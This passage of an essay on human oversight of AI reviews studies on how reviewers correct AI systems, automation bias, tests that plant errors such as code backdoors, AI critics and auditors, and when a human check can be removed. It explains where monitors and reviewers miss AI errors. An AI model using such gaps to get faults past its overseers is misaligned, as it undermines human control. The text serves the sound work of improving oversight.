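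Green's test could also block a system that would be an improvement, because officials without algorithms make mistakes and may be biased too. If an agency had to prove that its reviewers catch most of the algorithm's errors, it might keep an older process that makes more errors but doesn't have to pass such a test. It would be fairer to compare the whole new arrangement, including its reviewers, with the one it would replace. An algorithm might pass even if its reviewers add nothing, but the agency could then no longer cite them as a safeguard.

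## How oversight can keep human judgement effective

A reviewer can correct an AI system only when the reviewer is right and the system is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, an October 2026 study by Sander Lanbo Shi and colleagues, is the most direct test of how often that happens. The researchers recruited 416 people online and gave them 3,957 questions of the kind that overseers face, such as whether a chatbot was lying or an agent's plan was dangerous. At least three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, answered the same questions.

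### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues call the share of questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong the opportunity. The risk is the share that the AI gets right and people get wrong. A perfect selector would pick the right answer whenever either side had it, so it would beat the AI by exactly the opportunity and beat the people by exactly the risk. Its gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller number:

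$$\text{gain} = \min(\text{opportunity},\ \text{risk})$$

People were right on 62.5 percent of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3 percent. On 12.7 percent of the questions only the person was right (the opportunity), and on 15.5 percent only Sonnet was (the risk). Always choosing the right answer when either had it would therefore have raised accuracy to 78.0 percent. Adding a person to a model also raised this limit more than adding a second model did. On the questions set aside for testing, a perfect selector could reach 78 or 79 percent with a person and one of the models, but only about 75 percent with the two models together.

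The researchers then tried to help people with AI. In one version, Sonnet suggested three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. The accuracy of the human answers hardly changed, but people now made more of the same mistakes as Sonnet. The paper's figures imply this breakdown:

| Share of questions | People without help | People shown suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
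| Only people right (opportunity) | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right (risk) | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| Accuracy with perfect selection | 78.0% | 72.4% |

On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7 percent without suggestions to 20.6 percent with them, so the suggestions removed almost half of the corrections that people could have made. In one set of tasks, people recognised 89.7 percent of the dangerous plans without help and 81.2 percent with suggestions. A firm that looked only at overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the suggestions made little difference.

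Nobody has a perfect selector, and the ones Shi and colleagues tested did badly. They tried several rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's, across 260 combinations of datasets, partners and measures of confidence. Even when they kept the rule that did best on the test questions, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The rules relied on confidence, which was a poor guide. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were compared, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73 percent of the time, against 50 percent expected by chance.

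The raters were members of the public, so experts might have more to add. The researchers also picked tasks on which a screening model scored below 70 percent, so there may be less room for improvement in ordinary work. The people who saw suggestions may have differed from those who didn't, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies without confirmed random assignment. On two of the eight datasets, the standalone models could search the web while the assistants could not. The overlap in errors is consistent with research on automation bias, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

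### Evidence without the verdict

Selection has worked elsewhere. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI checked each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed with its final verdict. The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, and the human raters' majority vote was right on 80.6 percent.

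The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 percent and used the human verdict otherwise. People decided 280 sentences, about 15 percent of the total, and were right on 71.3 percent of them, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. That advantage of 11 points on a small share of the cases raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the 62 percent cutoff after seeing which cutoffs worked best, so the gain is probably slightly overstated, but a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

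Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways to help people with the uncertain sentences. Only showing the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly raised accuracy. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and was no worse on those it had misjudged. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Raters who see only the evidence have to judge it themselves instead of mostly accepting the AI's verdict.

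Combined accuracy was 91.3 percent with evidence-assisted raters, compared with 89.3 percent using ratings from an earlier round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In a later round, unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A design that helps beginners may therefore need to change within months.

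The two studies differ most in how well the AI's confidence indicated when it was likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same obstacle as Shi and colleagues. GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so selection gained only 0.4 points, although people were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions. Showing people evidence is promising, but the best support for it comes from fact-checking, where a short quote can settle the matter. There may be no such quote when people have to judge whether a chatbot is deceiving its user.

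### Recording the human judgement first

If a person writes down an answer before seeing the AI's, the AI can't influence that answer. This should make the person's errors less correlated with the AI's, which makes the second opinion more useful. Answering first also helps preserve uncertainty, since *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that even wrong advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know.

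*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI decide separately, and that their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 existing human judgements on skin cancer, fake videos, hotel reviews and other subjects. The procedure beat the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides, on all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points on average. The second person was needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

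Despite its better average, the procedure has a serious weakness for oversight. It was 10.4 points more accurate than the advisory arrangement when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. People who received advice tended to stick to their first answer, which made them less accurate when the AI was right but protected them when it was wrong. If the AI is right 77 percent of the time, as it was here, the new procedure avoids about eight mistaken rejections of the AI in every 100 cases but lets through nearly three more of its errors. It is therefore the better choice only if letting an AI error through does less than about three times as much harm as wrongly overruling the AI. That may be true of hotel reviews but is unlikely to be true of a dangerous command.

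If two people each judged before seeing the AI's answer, and the rule let either of them stop the AI, they would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Independent judgements let the firm choose between these rules according to the stakes, but no rule can recover what people would have thought on their own once they have seen the AI's answer.

The AI's judgement has to be independent too. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own diagnosis. The doctors who consulted it first scored 85 percent and the others 82 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. But the researchers noticed that when the AI received the doctor's answer along with the case, its supposedly independent analysis seemed to follow the doctor's, even though it had been instructed to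 analyse the case first. Withholding the doctor's answer until the AI had finished its analysis would avoid this. The trial also gives a reason for caution about having doctors form their own diagnosis first, because those who saw the AI's view first did better on final diagnoses and next steps.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a question-answering experiment in which players gave their own guess and then saw the answers of two AI systems. The teams got 81.7 percent right, compared with about three quarters for a benchmark that picked the best AI on the team. The players alone got a little over a third right, and only 7.7 percent of final answers differed from both AIs' answers, so the players contributed mostly by choosing between the two. This suggests that a reviewer may do better with competing answers from different systems than with a single recommendation.

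### Dividing the task

Dividing a task between people and AI prevents them from copying each other's mistakes on the parts that only one of them does. The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results for divided tasks, but someone still has to divide them well.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break difficult questions into smaller ones and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. On the questions where the model had been least confident, this raised human accuracy by 25 points for reading comprehension, 18 for a very hard academic exam and 10 for factual search. It did not improve accuracy on any of three deception tasks. The researchers think this is because the smaller questions focused on what the conversation was about rather than whether someone was lying. A fraud investigator would have the same problem if an assistant sent them invoices one at a time, because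 the fraud may be visible only when the invoices are compared.

Shi and colleagues tried a refined version in which the AI had to explain how each smaller question served the overall purpose. Overall human accuracy rose by two points, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. In the largest dataset, the AI had already answered 96 percent of the smaller questions, so people were mostly reviewing its work. Dividing the labour protects human judgement only if people do part of the work from scratch, and if that part covers enough of the whole for them to see what is wrong.

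### Fewer reviews, with more time for each

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a firm has 100 hours for review. Reviewers could spend two minutes on each of 3,000 randomly chosen outputs. About 30 would be wrong, and if reviewers catch half of those, the firm finds 15 errors. Or the firm could use a filter to choose 200 outputs and spend half an hour on each. If those contain 60 errors and reviewers catch 90 percent, the firm finds 54. But if the filter is no better than chance, the 200 outputs would contain only about two errors, and reviewing them carefully would achieve little.

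A system's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much review it needs, because the filter matters so much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

Breast cancer screening in Sweden provides the strongest evidence for concentrating human effort. Two radiologists normally read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a system in which AI decided how many radiologists should read each scan, using a trial of about 106,000 women. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10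 for risk, and only scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with the AI and 73.8 percent without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Earlier results showed that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent.

The AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sorting the scans. The trial also didn't test the AI alone. In a statement quoted by AJMC, a managed care journal, Gommers stressed that the system still requires at least one radiologist for each reading. The trial supports assigning second reviewers to the cases that need them, a smaller change than leaving most cases to the AI.

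*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested that larger change in fact-checking. Letting GPT-4o decide the statements it was confident about and sending the rest to people was about 1.6 points more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. People did almost as well on their share without seeing the AI's assessment as with it. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers used the earlier human results, without running a new experiment, to estimate how GPT-5.6 Sol would change this. They estimated that the best design would still send people some statements, but far fewer, and that its improvement over full automation would be negligible.

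More time helps only if reviewers know how to use it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects that caused no visible failure. People who missed these defects were often highly confident, because they had run generic checks that the faulty code could pass. Someone reviewing a program that calculates refunds should work out a few awkward cases by hand, such as a partial return bought with a discount, and compare the results with the program's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs is not enough for agents that act over many steps, since some mistakes are harmful or irreversible by the time there is an output to review.

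Any filter will also miss cases where the AI is confident but wrong. A firm therefore needs to send reviewers some randomly chosen outputs, even if few contain errors.

### Planted errors and AI critics

Planted errors can measure the sensitivity of a whole chain of review as well as that of a single reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share of AI agents' activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01 percent, so a test of the reviewers alone would not cover the rest. The paper proposes planting known flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, across all of the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If the monitors flag 40 of 100 flaws for human review and the reviewers catch 36 of those, the reviewers have caught 90 percent of the flaws they saw, but 64 of the 100 have still got through.

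*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that these tests measure only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Companies can partly make up for this by tracking real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording which AI outputs a person reviewed, what defects turned up later, how serious they were and how long they took to find. This would catch types of error nobody anticipated, but only after they had done some damage.

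Planted errors can also test AI critics, systems that look for faults in other work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. The seven that all of them missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information the paper needed. He did not count false alarms, but many false alarms would make the critics' reports much less useful to the person who has to pick out the real errors.

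A good AI critic lets a reviewer check a specific complaint instead of searching a whole document, which is usually easier. It is less clear whether the reviewer then improves on the critic's work. Jain and colleagues cite research on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model for finding bugs, which outperformed individual people, but a human-AI team using it did no better than the model alone. In their own experiment, giving raters two opposing AI arguments neither misled nor helped them. Litvak's evidence suggests that a reviewer with an AI critic should spend some of the time saved asking what is missing.

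*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) divides the work along similar lines. People noticed about 70 percent of one AI system's 22 recorded failures by looking at what users would see. Automated checks based on past failures were good at stopping repeats but had prevented none of the original failures. A program therefore rechecks the known problems every day, while people look for new ones. One small deployment can't establish that people will keep this advantage, but the division is sensible while they have it.

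Reviewers also need practice. As automated checking improves, people have less reason to learn to check things themselves, and those who see only a few hard cases may become worse at judging ordinary ones. Planted errors can also serve as training if reviewers are told afterwards what they missed. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study became much more accurate over successive rounds, so people can evidently learn the skill.

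### Checking the statement instead of the proof

Machine-checked proofs reduce the human task more than any other design. For the Riemann hypothesis, programs checked the 17 million lines of the proof, and people had to check only the short statement of the theorem. A reviewer with an hour can therefore spend the whole hour on that statement.

Reviewers can use the same method for software, where the statement describes what a program must do. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list of numbers and proves that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy that statement. The reviewer has to notice that the statement should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Omissions like this are easy to overlook, and all of Litvak's AI reviewers missed this type of error, so checking for them may be a good use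 of human attention. A firm could measure how well its reviewers catch them by planting incomplete statements among the sound ones.

The method requires a precise statement of what counts as success. A company can prove that its hiring software never reads the field for an applicant's age, but it can't prove fairness the same way, because people disagree about what fairness requires and the software might still infer age from a graduation date.

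### AI systems that check one another

Evans and colleagues propose overseeing AI through institutions, much as societies use courts, markets and bureaucracies with defined roles rather than relying on everyone being virtuous. In today's main method of aligning AI, people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. Evans and colleagues argue that this resembles a parent correcting a child and can't be extended to billions of agents. Under their proposal, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether the government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Each system would have a different mandate, such as transparency, equal treatment or due process, and people would hold some of the roles.

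This could solve the problem of scale, since an AI auditor can examine every hiring decision and a human inspector can't. But different mandates don't guarantee different errors. If two auditors each miss a share $m$ of violations and their error correlation is $r$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

If each auditor misses 10 percent of violations ($m$ = 10 percent) and their errors are unrelated, 1 percent of violations would get past both. Sonnet and Gemini had an error correlation of 0.60 in Shi and colleagues' study, and with that correlation 6.4 percent would get past both. With 0.41, the figure for people and a model, it would be 4.7 percent, provided that the person was as good an auditor as the AI. These correlations come from different tasks, but they show why two agencies that buy their auditors from the same company may get much less protection than they expect.

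Evans and colleagues propose that auditors check one another, so that no system regulates itself. That helps when one auditor can spot another's mistake, but when they miss the same problem or disagree, something other than an auditor's opinion has to settle the matter. For example, a government could deliberately build a discriminatory hiring algorithm and see whether the labour department's AI flags it. Officials could understand the result even if they couldn't follow the AI's reasoning. Appeals from rejected applicants would provide another check, and might reveal kinds of discrimination that nobody had thought to test for.

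The proposal therefore still needs people to write the mandates, decide which one prevails when they conflict, commission the tests and act on the results. A transparency auditor might recommend that a company publish its reasons for each rejection, while a privacy auditor might recommend keeping them secret, and the right balance depends partly on what the public wants. There are fairly few of these decisions, so people could give them proper time. But they are difficult, and people will probably rely on AI for advice.

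The comparison with a court is less helpful for keeping people involved than Evans and colleagues suggest. They write that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. If only performance matters, an AI could eventually fill all of these roles. Juries are different because defendants have a claim to be judged by fellow citizens, which a better-informed panel of outsiders would not satisfy. Institutions that want to reserve roles for people will need similar reasons, and will still have to ensure that those people understand the case.

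### When to remove a reviewer

A reviewer who catches few errors can make a system more dangerous, because engineers who know that someone reviews everything may test the system less carefully. If 20 of 1,000 outputs contain errors and the reviewer rejects 60 outputs at random, about 19 of the errors will get through. If less careful testing raises the number of errors to 25, between 23 and 24 will get through, which is more than the 20 that would get through with careful engineers and no reviewer.

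*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight", and recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their employer to judge independently. If they lack one of these, it is usually best to provide it. For example, a doctor who can't see patient records should be given access to them, since dismissing the doctor wouldn't help patients.

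Removing a human reviewer is safer than keeping one when the reviewer still catches almost nothing after a fair attempt to fix the job, and when their presence leads others to relax or takes money from a safeguard that works. A low catch rate alone does not justify removal, because a reviewer who stops one error in ten is worth keeping if each error could kill someone and nothing else would catch it. A firm that removes the reviewer should tell everyone who relied on the review that it has ended. Someone must keep the power to stop the system, and people harmed by its decisions must still be able to appeal to a person who can reverse them.

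Organisations should gather evidence before they remove a human check. Sweden's trial compared the new system with having two radiologists read every scan, and followed the women for two years before drawing conclusions about missed cancers. Anthropic tested people and an automated check on the same dangerous commands before it stopped asking most Claude Code users for permission by default. The automated check caught far more than the people did, so keeping permission requests as the main safeguard would have been hard to defend.
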